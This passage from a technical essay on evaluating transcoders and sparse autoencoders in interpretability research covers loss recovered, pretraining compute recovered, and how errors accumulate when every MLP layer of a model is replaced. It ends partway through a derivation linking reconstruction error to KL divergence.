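A cross-entropy increase of 0.1 nats is hard to judge without knowing how much the layer matters. In the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs did, at roughly comparable FVU. They suggest that this is because one layer's output is typically a small fraction of the residual stream, so a large error in that output is a small error in the stream. When a transcoder replaces a single MLP layer, a small loss increase may therefore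 reflect the layer's small role more than the transcoder's quality.

To adjust for this, researchers often compare the spliced model with one in which they have ablated the layer, or removed its contribution:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 100% means splicing in the transcoder doesn't raise the loss, and 0% means the transcoder is no better than the ablation. Zero ablation sets the MLP output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average output over a dataset, so every token gets the same vector.

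The same transcoder, with the same effect on the model, can get different scores depending on the choice of ablation. If the original loss is 3.0 and the spliced loss is 3.1, the transcoder recovers $0.4/0.5 = 80\%$ when the ablated loss is 3.5, and $9.9/10 = 99\%$ when the ablated loss is 13.

Those two ablated losses could come from the same layer. Some layers add a large constant vector to the residual stream, which later layers come to depend on. Zero ablation removes the constant and could raise the loss to 13, while mean ablation keeps it and might raise the loss only to 3.5. A transcoder with no active features that outputs the mean for every token would then have a spliced loss of 3.5, so against zero ablation it would recover $(13 - 3.5)/10 = 95\%$. A score of 99% on this layer would be only four percentage points better than a constant vector, so it wouldn't show that a transcoder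 is nearly perfect.

Mean ablation is the better default for this reason, and it is also the baseline that FVU uses.

Even with mean ablation, the score is hard to compare between layers. Suppose ablating layer A raises the loss by 0.05 nats and splicing in its transcoder raises it by 0.02, while for layer B the increases are 2 nats and 0.1. Layer A's transcoder scores 60% and layer B's scores 95%, even though splicing in layer B's transcoder raises the loss five times as much. The score also becomes unstable when ablation barely raises the loss. If ablating a layer raises the loss by 0.02 nats, an error of 0.005 nats in measuring the spliced loss changes the score by 25 percentage points.

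Reporting the three losses themselves avoids all of these problems. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, plot the spliced losses of their dictionaries alongside the original loss as the best case and the mean-ablated loss as the worst.

### Pretraining compute recovered

Loss recovered compares the spliced model with a model that is missing a layer, which is a low bar. A stricter test compares it with the original model at an earlier stage of training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a measure of this kind called pretraining compute recovered. To calculate it, a researcher measures the altered model's loss on validation text, finds the point in training when the original had the same loss, and expresses the compute used by then as a percentage of the total training compute. A score of 10%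 means that the altered model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into thousands of simple matrices, called subcomponents, instead of using transcoders. They train a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is on each token, then run the model with the less important ones removed or scaled down, which they call masking. On average, 205 of the about 10,000 subcomponents in use have an importance above zero on each token.

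| Subcomponents in the run | Validation loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each scaled by a random factor between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The masked versions recover between 8% and 27%. The 27% figure is slightly inflated, because under random scaling even a subcomponent with no importance keeps half its strength on average. When the model runs only on the subcomponents that the method marks as important, it recovers 8% to 12%.

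The scale is very uneven. Raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats lowers compute recovered by 73 percentage points, but raising it from 2.94 to 3.02 lowers it by less than 4. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so the last few hundredths of a nat take a lot of compute. Compute recovered can therefore expose small losses of quality that loss recovered would hide. If ablation had raised this model's loss to 5 nats, a spliced loss of 3.02 would have scored 86% on loss recovered but 8% on compute recovered.

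The only earlier figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is about 10%, reported in 2024 for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes this as performance equivalent to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues think their range compares favourably, since they decompose the whole model and the autoencoder replaces activations at only one layer.

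They caution that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute about equally efficiently. If a developer trains a small model for a very long time, the last half of training may lower the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat. If splicing in the replacement layer raises the loss by that much, the effect is equivalent to losing half the training compute. For a model whose loss was still falling steeply when training stopped, the same increase might be equivalent to losing only a few percent of the compute.

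The GPT-4 autoencoder also reads the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), so it has to reconstruct everything that the earlier layers have passed on. This is a much harder test than replacing one MLP output. The reference point may differ too. OpenAI's wording could refer to a separate, smaller training run, while Bushnaq and colleagues use the original model's own training curve. A model partway through a long run often has a higher loss than one from a run planned to end at that point, because the learning rate is still high. Using the training curve would then give a higher percentage for the same loss.

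So we can't tell from the 10% and the 8% to 27% figures which method is more faithful. Within one model, however, the measure complements the raw loss increase well. Computing it requires the loss at many points in training, which outside researchers can get only for models with published checkpoints.

### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders in 2024

Researchers first measured the cross-entropy increase from transcoders to test whether they were less faithful than SAEs. There was reason to expect this, because a transcoder has to compute the MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE on an MLP output receives the true output and only has to compress and reconstruct it.

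Dunefsky and colleagues spliced transcoders and SAEs of varying sparsity into GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and measured the loss on the same 3.2 million tokens of web text. At matched sparsity, the transcoders gave a loss as low as the SAEs did or lower in all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size.

Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a set of transcoders for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with their SAEs on the MLP outputs. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the loss more. They offer four possible explanations:

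- Transcoders may not scale to larger models or newer architectures as well as SAEs do. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which one projection of the input multiplies another, and GPT-2 does not.
- The JumpReLU activation function may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two studies may contain an implementation error, either in the Gemma transcoders or in the earlier SAEs.
- Other improvements in training may have helped SAEs more. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and took no special steps against dead features, which never activate.

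Gated MLPs are a more plausible explanation than model size alone. A transcoder feature is a thresholded linear function of the input, so approximating the products in a gated MLP may take many features. The transcoders' advantage grew between GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, so if size were the cause, the trend would have had to reverse between 1.4 billion parameters and Gemma's 2.6 billion. The published comparison can't separate the effect of gating from the other explanations, because the architecture, the activation function and the training recipe all changed together.

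The choice of training settings may also have favoured the winner in each study. Dunefsky and colleagues picked a learning rate by testing transcoders and then used it for the SAEs too, and they acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders the same way as their MLP SAEs, except that they initialised the encoder separately from the decoder and didn't subtract the decoder bias from the input. A fair test would require tuning each method separately on the same model.

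Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that transcoders and SAEs are about equally unfaithful, as measured by the increase in loss. Equal increases wouldn't show that the two make the same mistakes, and the researchers leave a comparison of the errors to later work.

### A comparison on a model with known sparse neurons

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the correct set of features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid this problem by training a five-layer model on short children's stories, with MLP layers that are sparse from the start. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but keeps the eight most active at each token and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, one from each active neuron.

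The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. In an automated test, a language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict whether the neuron would activate on new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same validation loss.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer with identical settings. Each had 8,192 features, eight of them active per token, to match the layer itself. They measured the normalised reconstruction error and how well each method recovered the neurons' output vectors. For every neuron, they found the learned decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity to the neuron's output vector, and averaged these similarities. They repeated the comparison with other sparsity levels and two other training methods, using three random seeds each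 time.

| Sparsity method and active features | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 | 2.4% | 6.8% | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 | 3.6% | 5.3% | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better in every row. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reach a low error with features that are geometrically convenient but don't correspond to anything the network computes. A transcoder is less able to do this because it has to reproduce the layer's output from its input.

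This is good evidence that predicting an MLP's output from its input can be as accurate as reconstructing the output from itself. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the test suits transcoders unusually well. A transcoder could reach zero error by copying the layer's weights. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the SAE's decoder could also have represented the true vectors exactly. But the SAE's encoder would still have to identify which eight vectors were summed, and a single linear layer followed by TopK may not be able to do that, because 8,192 vectors in a 256-dimensional space overlap a great deal.

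They reply that the transcoder still performs better when its sparsity rule differs from the layer's. This supports their argument, but all the transcoder variants still compute linear scores from the input and keep the strongest, much as the layer does. A gated MLP like Gemma 2's works differently, so the result may not hold for it.

The experiment also doesn't settle the disagreement over loss, because it compares reconstruction and recovered vectors but doesn't measure the loss after splicing. The obvious next step would be to splice separately tuned transcoders and SAEs into the same gated model and report both the KL divergence and the loss increase.

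A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly even when its features only approximately match the layer's actual neurons. With eight active features, this transcoder reconstructed about 99% of the output, but its average similarity to the true vectors was only 0.709. Part of the gap may come from rare neurons, because the similarity score counts every neuron equally, including the 3.5% that almost never activate, while the reconstruction error depends mostly on the common ones.

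## Replacing every layer at once and tracking how errors accumulate

When researchers replace one MLP layer with a transcoder, the other layers are unchanged, and later ones may compensate for some of the transcoder's error. A full replacement model has no original MLP layers left to do that. Each transcoder also reads a residual stream that earlier transcoders have changed. The errors may add up, grow or partly cancel on the way to the output, and single-layer tests can't show which.

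### Three evaluation protocols

Single-layer evaluation splices in one transcoder at a time. It measures how much damage each transcoder does on its own, when its inputs come from the original network and all later layers are unchanged.

In clean-input evaluation, researchers replace all MLP outputs at once but compute the replacements from activations recorded in the original network. All the transcoders' errors enter the residual stream without affecting any transcoder's input. This measures the combined damage from the reconstruction errors that transcoders make on the original network's activations.

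In error-propagating evaluation, each transcoder receives the residual stream computed with all earlier transcoders in place. This is the replacement model as defined at the start, and only this protocol shows whether the transcoders can replace the MLP layers without activations from the original model.

In pseudocode, for one text and a model with L layers:

```
CLEAN-INPUT
run the original; save every MLP input x[1..L]
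                  and the output distribution p
r = embed(tokens)
for l = 1 to L:
    r = r + attention[l](r)
    r = r + transcoder[l](x[1..l])    # saved inputs
q = softmax(unembed(r))
return KL(p || q)

ERROR-PROPAGATING
run the original; save the output distribution p
r = embed(tokens)
for l = 1 to L:
    r = r + attention[l](r)
    z[l] = normalise(r)
    r = r + transcoder[l](z[1..l])    # inputs from this run
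q = softmax(unembed(r))
return KL(p || q)
```

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) uses only the last entry in its list of inputs, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses all of them. The code check from single-layer splicing also works here. With the true MLP layers in place of the transcoders, both protocols should give a KL divergence of zero.

Clean-input evaluation is usually the easier test, but it can be the harder one. If the original model's later MLP layers tend to correct small errors in the residual stream, good transcoders will too, but only if they receive the altered stream. Using clean inputs avoids unfamiliar activations but also prevents this correction.

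In both versions above, the attention layers run on the altered stream, so errors can also change which positions attend to which. Some researchers prevent this. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) trained transcoders for a six-layer model of protein sequences. Performance fell substantially when errors could pass through attention as well as the MLP layers, so the researchers held the attention outputs at the original model's values. With attention outputs fixed this way, their CLT had an F1 score of 0.82 on a protein classification task, compared with 0.92 for the original and 0.50 for PLTs. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) The 0.82 isn't comparable with a result from a run in which errors pass through both attention and MLP layers, because the attention outputs came from the original model.

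Any report of a full replacement's fidelity therefore needs to state where the transcoders' inputs came from and whether attention was live or fixed. The training method also matters, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that methods trained end to end, on the model's final output, are less robust than their own when training and evaluation protocols differ.

### Why earlier replacements produce unfamiliar inputs

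Researchers usually train transcoders on the original network's activations, a practice called teacher forcing. In a full replacement, every transcoder after the first therefore receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as "off-distribution".

Sparse transcoders may handle inputs altered by earlier errors worse than the MLP layers they imitate. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.00 and its encoder gives 1.02 on the original network's activations. The feature then adds 1.02 times its decoder vector to the output. If earlier errors lower the encoder's value to 0.99, the feature switches off and adds nothing. TopK has a similar problem, because a small change can replace the weakest active feature with the one ranked just below it. An MLP layer's nonlinearity is usually continuous, so the same small change in input would alter its output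 only slightly.

Training also barely constrains how a transcoder responds to changes along directions in which the original model's activations hardly vary. A transcoder at an earlier layer can easily produce an error in one of these directions. Collecting activations from the original model on more text won't help much, because they will hardly vary in those directions either. Researchers can instead train transcoders on inputs that contain errors from earlier layers, though this makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

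### The error recursion

Let $r^{\ell}$ be the original's residual stream entering block $\ell$, at all token positions, and let $\tilde r^{\ell}$ be the replacement model's. The accumulated error is

$$\delta^{\ell} = \tilde r^{\ell} - r^{\ell}$$

Both models start from the same embeddings, so $\delta^{1} = 0$. Write $B^{\ell}$ for the original block, including its attention layer and its residual connection, and $\hat B^{\ell}$ for the same block with a transcoder in place of the MLP layer. Then

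$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \hat B^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell}) - B^{\ell}(r^{\ell})$$

Adding and subtracting $B^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell})$, the output of the original block on the altered stream, splits this into two parts:

$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \left[B^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell}) - B^{\ell}(r^{\ell})\right] + \left[\hat B^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell}) - B^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell})\right]$$

The left bracket is the original block's own response to a changed input. For a small error, it is approximately $J^{\ell}\delta^{\ell}$, where the Jacobian $J^{\ell}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the block's outputs with respect to its inputs. The right bracket is the new local error, $\epsilon^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell})$: the transcoder's output minus what the true MLP layer would have produced from the same altered stream. So

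$$\delta^{\ell+1} \approx J^{\ell}\,\delta^{\ell} + \epsilon^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell})$$

The local error itself changes as the inputs drift. As long as no feature crosses its threshold,

$$\epsilon^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell}) \approx \epsilon^{\ell}(r^{\ell}) + (\hat J^{\ell} - J^{\ell})\,\delta^{\ell}$$

where $\hat J^{\ell}$ is the Jacobian of the replacement block. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures $\epsilon^{\ell}(r^{\ell})$, the error on clean inputs. It contains no direct information about $\hat J^{\ell} - J^{\ell}$, so two transcoders with the same FVU can behave very differently once their inputs drift. Comparing the derivatives of transcoders and MLP layers, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, addresses the part that FVU leaves out.

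Applying the recursion from the first layer to the last gives the error that reaches the output:

$$\delta^{L+1} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} J^{L} J^{L-1} \cdots J^{\ell+1}\,\epsilon^{\ell}(\tilde r^{\ell})$$

An error passes through every block after the layer where it arises, so errors from early layers pass through the most blocks. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the local error at layer 10 depends on the drift at every layer from 1 to 10.

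In the same derivation, evaluating on clean inputs keeps the transcoders' inputs from drifting, so each local error stays at $\epsilon^{\ell}(r^{\ell})$ and the Jacobians contain only the attention layer and the residual connection. If researchers also fix the attention outputs, the final error is the sum of the local errors.

### A toy calculation

The following numbers are invented and don't estimate the error of any real model. Take 17 layers, the number of MLP layers in 18L, whose first layer has none. Suppose each transcoder adds an error equal to 1% of the residual stream's squared norm, the errors point in unrelated directions, and the stream's norm stays constant. If each later layer multiplies the norm of an existing error by $g$, the final squared error is

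$$1\% \times \sum_{k=0}^{16} g^{2k}$$

| Effect of each later layer on the error's norm | $g$ | Final squared error, as a share of the stream's |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1.0 | 17% |
| Increases it by 10% | 1.1 | 117% |

All three models would have identical layer-by-layer reconstruction scores. In the last one, the error is larger than the signal.

If errors grow by 10% per layer, the first five layers account for about 64% of the final squared error, although their transcoders are no worse than the others. Improving a transcoder near the input would therefore reduce the final error far more than improving one near the output.

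The assumption that the errors are unrelated also matters a lot. An error with 1% of the squared norm has 10% of the norm. If all 17 errors pointed in the same direction and passed through unchanged, they would add up to 170% of the norm, or 289% of the squared norm, which is 17 times the result for unrelated errors.

### What dampens errors and what amplifies them

Normalisation removes some errors completely. If a transcoder's error only lengthens a token's residual stream vector, the next normalisation step scales it back. Growth of the residual stream also reduces the relative size of errors. If the stream's squared norm increases tenfold between an early layer and the last, an error whose squared norm starts at 1% of the stream's and passes through unchanged ends at 0.1%.

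Whether errors cancel depends on how they relate across layers. The total of unrelated errors grows more slowly than their number, as the toy calculation shows, and opposite errors cancel. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can add up. For example, if a sparsity penalty makes every transcoder underestimate its output, the errors from several layers may point in similar directions.

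An error also has no effect on the prediction if it lies in a direction that no later encoder, attention head or output weight reads. Drift that leaves an inactive feature below its threshold doesn't change that feature's output either, but drift large enough to cross the threshold changes it abruptly.

*DifFRACT*, which replaced MLP layers in an image generator, provides some direct evidence of amplification. It also built local replacement models, which match the original exactly in theory but differ from it by tiny rounding errors in practice. On the prompt it examined, the mean absolute difference between the local replacement model and the original grew at each of 16 blocks. By the last block, the difference was about 0.006 in the part of the network that processes the image and 0.018 in the part that processes the text.

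The image generator runs four times to produce one picture, removing some noise at each step. Using the local replacement model only for the last step changed the final result by a mean squared difference of about 0.00008. Using it only for the first step, and the original network for the rest, gave a difference of 0.025, about 300 times as large. If rounding errors are about equally large at every step, the original network produced that growth. The final error was still small because the initial error was tiny. A transcoder that misses 20% of an MLP layer's output starts with a much larger error.

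### The 50% figure for 18L

As reported earlier, the replacement model built from the largest CLT on 18L had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues measured this with attention computed live and errors propagating through the layers.

The prompts were a random sample of varied text similar to language models' training data. To exclude "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common word, where almost any language model would give the same answer, the researchers kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80%.

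The confidence limit lowers the score. If the original gives its top token 95% probability, only large errors in the replacement will put another token first, but if it gives that token 40% and the runner-up 35%, a small error is enough. The requirement that the original be correct probably raises the score, because the text tends to support the token that actually comes next, and a damaged model can often still pick up on that support. Where the original guesses wrong, several candidates may be equally plausible.

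An invented example shows how much filtering the tokens could change the score. Suppose the original model is correct and confident on 400 of 1,000 tokens, correct but unsure on 200, and wrong on 400, and the replacement matches it on 95% of the first group, 50% of the second and 40% of the third. The filtered score, which counts only the second group, is then 50%, but agreement over all tokens is 64%.

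Agreement on ordinary text can be high even between quite different models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a mathematics model with a version further trained in step-by-step reasoning. The two ranked the same token first at 61% of positions in text written by the reasoning model. So 50% on the filtered tokens of 18L may well be a better result than 61% on unfiltered text, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

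Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with two baselines: per-layer transcoders (PLTs), and the original network's neurons with every activation below a threshold set to zero. Agreement with the original network increased with dictionary size, and CLTs did better than PLTs. The neuron baseline's score depends on the threshold, and so does its interpretability, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret than weakly active ones. The right threshold for comparing the methods is the one the researchers marked, where the remaining activations and the transcoder features had about the same automated interpretability ratings.

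Shabalin and Piotrowski's corrected version showed that thresholded neurons can be a hard baseline to beat, so a cross-layer transcoder that beats per-layer transcoders isn't necessarily the most faithful option at its level of interpretability.

The average KL divergence on the same prompts would also help, because top-1 agreement doesn't measure how much the two models' output distributions differed on the half where their top predictions didn't match.

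### A single-cell model with a large loss increase

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami et al., 2025) reports the loss and KL divergence for a full replacement. The original model is a version of Pythia-410M that other researchers had trained on biological data. It takes the names of a cell's genes, ordered mainly by activity, and predicts the cell's type. Hosokawa and colleagues trained an 8,192-feature transcoder for every MLP layer, using 60 million tokens, then compared three models on validation data.

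| Model | Validation loss | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 | 0 |
| All MLP layers replaced by transcoders | 4.63 | 2.41 |
| All MLP layers removed | 12.67 | 10.52 |

The paper concludes that the transcoders capture a significant part of what the MLP layers do. The transcoders recover 79% of the loss relative to a model with no MLP layers, but that baseline is extremely easy to beat. Assigning equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats, and the model without MLP layers does worse than that. Mean ablation would have been a more demanding baseline.

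The absolute increase is more informative. A rise of 2.15 nats means that, on geometric average, the replacement model gives the correct token about 12% of the probability that the original does. Anyone who studied it in place of the original would be studying a much worse predictor.

Spread evenly across Pythia-410M's 24 layers, the increase would be only 0.09 nats per layer, which would look acceptable in most single-layer tests. The true single-layer increases might be smaller or larger, depending on how the errors interact, but a researcher who saw only those figures could easily miss how poor the full replacement is.

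### An image generator with some layers left intact

*DifFRACT* studies the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], whose first 19 blocks process image and text in separate streams, each with its own MLP layer. It replaces both MLP layers in the first 16 blocks with transcoders, 32 in total. The other three blocks of this type are unchanged, as are the 38 later blocks that process image and text together. The replacement therefore covers every MLP layer in the part of the network studied, but most of the network's blocks are original.

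By the end of training, the FVU was between 4% and 30% for the image transcoders and between 0.1% and 1.1% for the text transcoders. The researchers then generated images from 512 prompts with each model and compared the final latents, the compressed representations that the system decodes into pictures. The two models' latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 and an average squared difference of 0.479.

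One latent has a cosine similarity of 0.784, so even the best rescaling would leave a normalised error of about 39%. That is higher than any single transcoder's FVU, although the two measures apply to different objects. The errors passed through 16 replaced blocks in each of four denoising steps, and the 41 unchanged blocks may have reduced or amplified them.

The pictures lost mostly fine detail and looked better than the score of 0.784 suggests. A latent comparison penalises every difference, including ones a viewer would not care about. The score would be easier to judge next to a reference value, such as the similarity between two pictures the original model makes from the same prompt with different starting noise.

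### Task accuracy can rise while fidelity falls

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* contains the most detailed set of full and partial replacements. The study used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of written class names. CLIP's image encoder has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. It splits the image into patches, turns each patch into a token, and adds a CLS token, whose final vector represents the whole image.

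The researchers trained CLTs on the original's activations and then ran error-propagating evaluation. They could replace the MLP outputs for the CLS token only, for the patches only, or for all tokens. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, the larger-patch version of CLIP gave these results:

| Outputs replaced | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Predictions that changed | KL divergence |
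|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token, all 12 layers | +0.07 | 10.4% | 0.034 |
| Patches, last two layers | −0.13 | 2.5% | 0.002 |
| Patches, last five layers | +0.05 | 15.0% | 0.079 |
| Patches, all 12 layers | −11.1 | 35.2% | 0.412 |

Replacing the CLS outputs in every layer slightly raised accuracy, but the model changed its answer on one image in ten. Some wrong answers became right, about as many right answers became wrong, and the rest changed from one wrong class to another. The middle two rows are stronger evidence against using accuracy to measure fidelity. Replacing the last two layers lowered accuracy and replacing the last five raised it, even though the two-layer replacement was far closer to the original by every other measure.

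Accuracy sometimes rose by much more. With a version of TopK that keeps the features with the largest absolute values, replacing the patch outputs in layers 8 to 11 raised accuracy from 61.65% to 63.53%. The gain might make the model more useful, but it is also evidence that the replacement differs from the original.

The good results for the CLS token are limited evidence of faithfulness, because it is only one of this model's 50 tokens and the original MLP layers still process all the patches it collects information from in that test. Replacing the outputs for all tokens in all layers reduced accuracy to 51.12% with ordinary TopK.

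In the same test, PLTs did better than CLTs on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

This is the opposite of what Ameisen and colleagues found for 18L and what Tsui and colleagues found for proteins. A CLT might be more vulnerable to drift, because features computed from a distorted early input contribute directly to every later reconstruction. But Tsui and colleagues held attention fixed, the vision comparison measures accuracy, and only the 18L comparison measures agreement on the output with nothing held fixed. The evidence that CLTs are more faithful in full replacement is therefore limited, and comes mainly from one language model.

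### Partial and full replacement in Transcoder Adapters

Hu and colleagues replace something smaller than an MLP layer. They want to know what reasoning training changed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each of the 28 layers, they keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder to supply the difference:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}^{\ell}(x) + \text{TC}^{\ell}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}^{\ell}(x)$$

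Attention and all other parameters come from the reasoning model. The transcoders, called adapters, have 8,192 features each. The five versions average from 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, far fewer than transcoders that have to reproduce a whole MLP layer.

| Model | Positions where its top token differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLP layers, no adapters | 28.5% |
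| Adapters, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| Adapters, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Base MLP layers fine-tuned to match the reasoning model | 8.5% |

Compared with the model without adapters, which is the proper baseline, the densest adapters reduce disagreement by 19.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the MLP layers directly, solely to lower the KL divergence from the reasoning model, reduces disagreement by 20 points, which is close to the best result one could expect from the training data. These results don't show that transcoders can replace whole MLP layers with 91% agreement, because most of the computation here still happens in the base model's MLP layers.

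Hu and colleagues also let the models write long answers, so errors could accumulate from token to token as well as from layer to layer. They cut off responses that became highly repetitive. This happened in 0.2% of responses from the reasoning model, 3.3% with the densest adapters, 12.0% with the sparsest, and 31.6% without adapters. Measuring next-token agreement on fixed text wouldn't have revealed this repetition.

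For one set of adapters, with 1.4 active features per layer, replacing only the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer always gave a lower KL divergence from the reasoning model than replacing all layers. The divergence fell steadily as more of the reasoning model's own layers were restored.

Replacing only some of the layers tests whether transcoders correct one another's mistakes. If the transcoder at layer 20 had learned to correct a mistake made by the one at layer 5, the full replacement would look faithful, but replacing only the first ten layers would leave the mistake uncorrected and could give a higher KL divergence than replacing all 28. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of this and conclude that each adapter approximates its own layer. However, they had trained the adapters partly on mixtures of original and replaced layers. Without that training, the error in the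 residual stream remained low, but the KL divergence under partial replacement increased, most of all when they replaced the last $k$ layers.

### Finding the layers that do the damage

If a full replacement performs badly, a researcher can run three series of tests with live attention:

1. Replace one layer at a time, and plot the KL divergence against the layer's position.
2. Replace layers 1 to $k$, for every $k$. The later layers are original, so the curve shows how well they tolerate the errors that have built up by layer $k$.
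3. Replace the last $k$ layers, for every $k$. The earliest replaced layer receives clean inputs, and everything after it has to cope with the errors.

In the full replacement, it also helps to plot the normalised error of the residual stream at every depth:

$$\frac{\|\tilde r^{\ell} - r^{\ell}\|^2}{\|r^{\ell}\|^2}$$

A sudden rise in this curve identifies a layer that adds a large error or amplifies an existing one. The massive activations discussed earlier can inflate the denominator and make the error look small, so it is best to exclude the tokens that have them or plot the median over tokens. The KL curves are still necessary because this measure doesn't account for how sensitive later layers are to the error.

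The sum of the single-layer KL divergences is a useful reference for the divergence with every layer replaced. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the errors from two replaced layers change the logits in unrelated ways, replacing both layers gives roughly the sum of their separate divergences. If the errors change the logits identically, the result is four times either divergence, or twice the sum.

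Suppose the single-layer divergences add up to 0.3 nats, but the full replacement diverges by 1.2 nats. Clean-input evaluation can narrow down the cause. If it gives 1.1 nats, the reconstruction errors reinforce one another even without drifting inputs. If it gives 0.35 nats, most of the excess appears only when transcoders receive altered inputs.

In that second case, the researcher can test every layer further by feeding its altered input from the error-propagating run to both the transcoder and the original MLP layer. The researcher then compares the difference between their outputs with the transcoder's error on clean input. If the error is much larger on altered inputs, the transcoder generalises poorly and needs different training. If it is about the same size, the original network's own blocks are amplifying the errors, and reducing reconstruction error in the early layers is the better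 remedy.

The vision study provides a series of the third type. This is the accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ordinary TopK when the researchers replaced the patch outputs from a given layer up to layer 11, according to the supplementary material:

| First replaced layer | Accuracy | Change from adding this layer, points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.69% | −0.35 |
| 6 | 61.16% | −0.53 |
| 5 | 59.52% | −1.64 |
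| 4 | 57.02% | −2.50 |
| 3 | 54.20% | −2.82 |
| 2 | 52.86% | −1.34 |
| 1 | 51.61% | −1.25 |
| 0 | 51.12% | −0.49 |

Adding layers 3 and 4 to the replacement reduces accuracy the most. Yet the CLT reconstructs layers 7 to 9 worst, explaining about 86% of the variance there, compared with at least 96% at layer 0. Someone using only the reconstruction scores to choose which transcoder to improve would have picked the wrong layers.

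Accuracy exaggerates the difference between early and late layers, though. In the earlier table, extending the patch replacement from the last two layers to the last five raised the KL divergence from 0.002 to 0.079, about 0.026 per added layer. Extending it to the remaining seven raised it to 0.412, about 0.048 per layer. Replacing the early layers is still worse by this measure, but replacing layers 7 to 9 also does damage that barely shows in the accuracy figures.

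## When good reconstruction and matching outputs come apart

In the vision study, replacing the layers with the worst reconstruction did not reduce accuracy the most. This can happen because squared error doesn't account for how later layers respond to an error. Expanding the KL divergence to second order shows which errors matter to the output.

### From a reconstruction error to a KL divergence

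Let $z$ be the original's logits at one position, $p = \text{softmax}(z)$ its next-token distribution, and $\delta$ the change that splicing makes to the logits. The spliced model's distribution is then $q = \text{softmax}(z + \delta)$, and substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\delta_v} - \sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v$$

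For small $\delta$, expanding the exponential and the logarithm makes the first-order terms cancel. The second-order terms are

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v\Big)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)\delta$$

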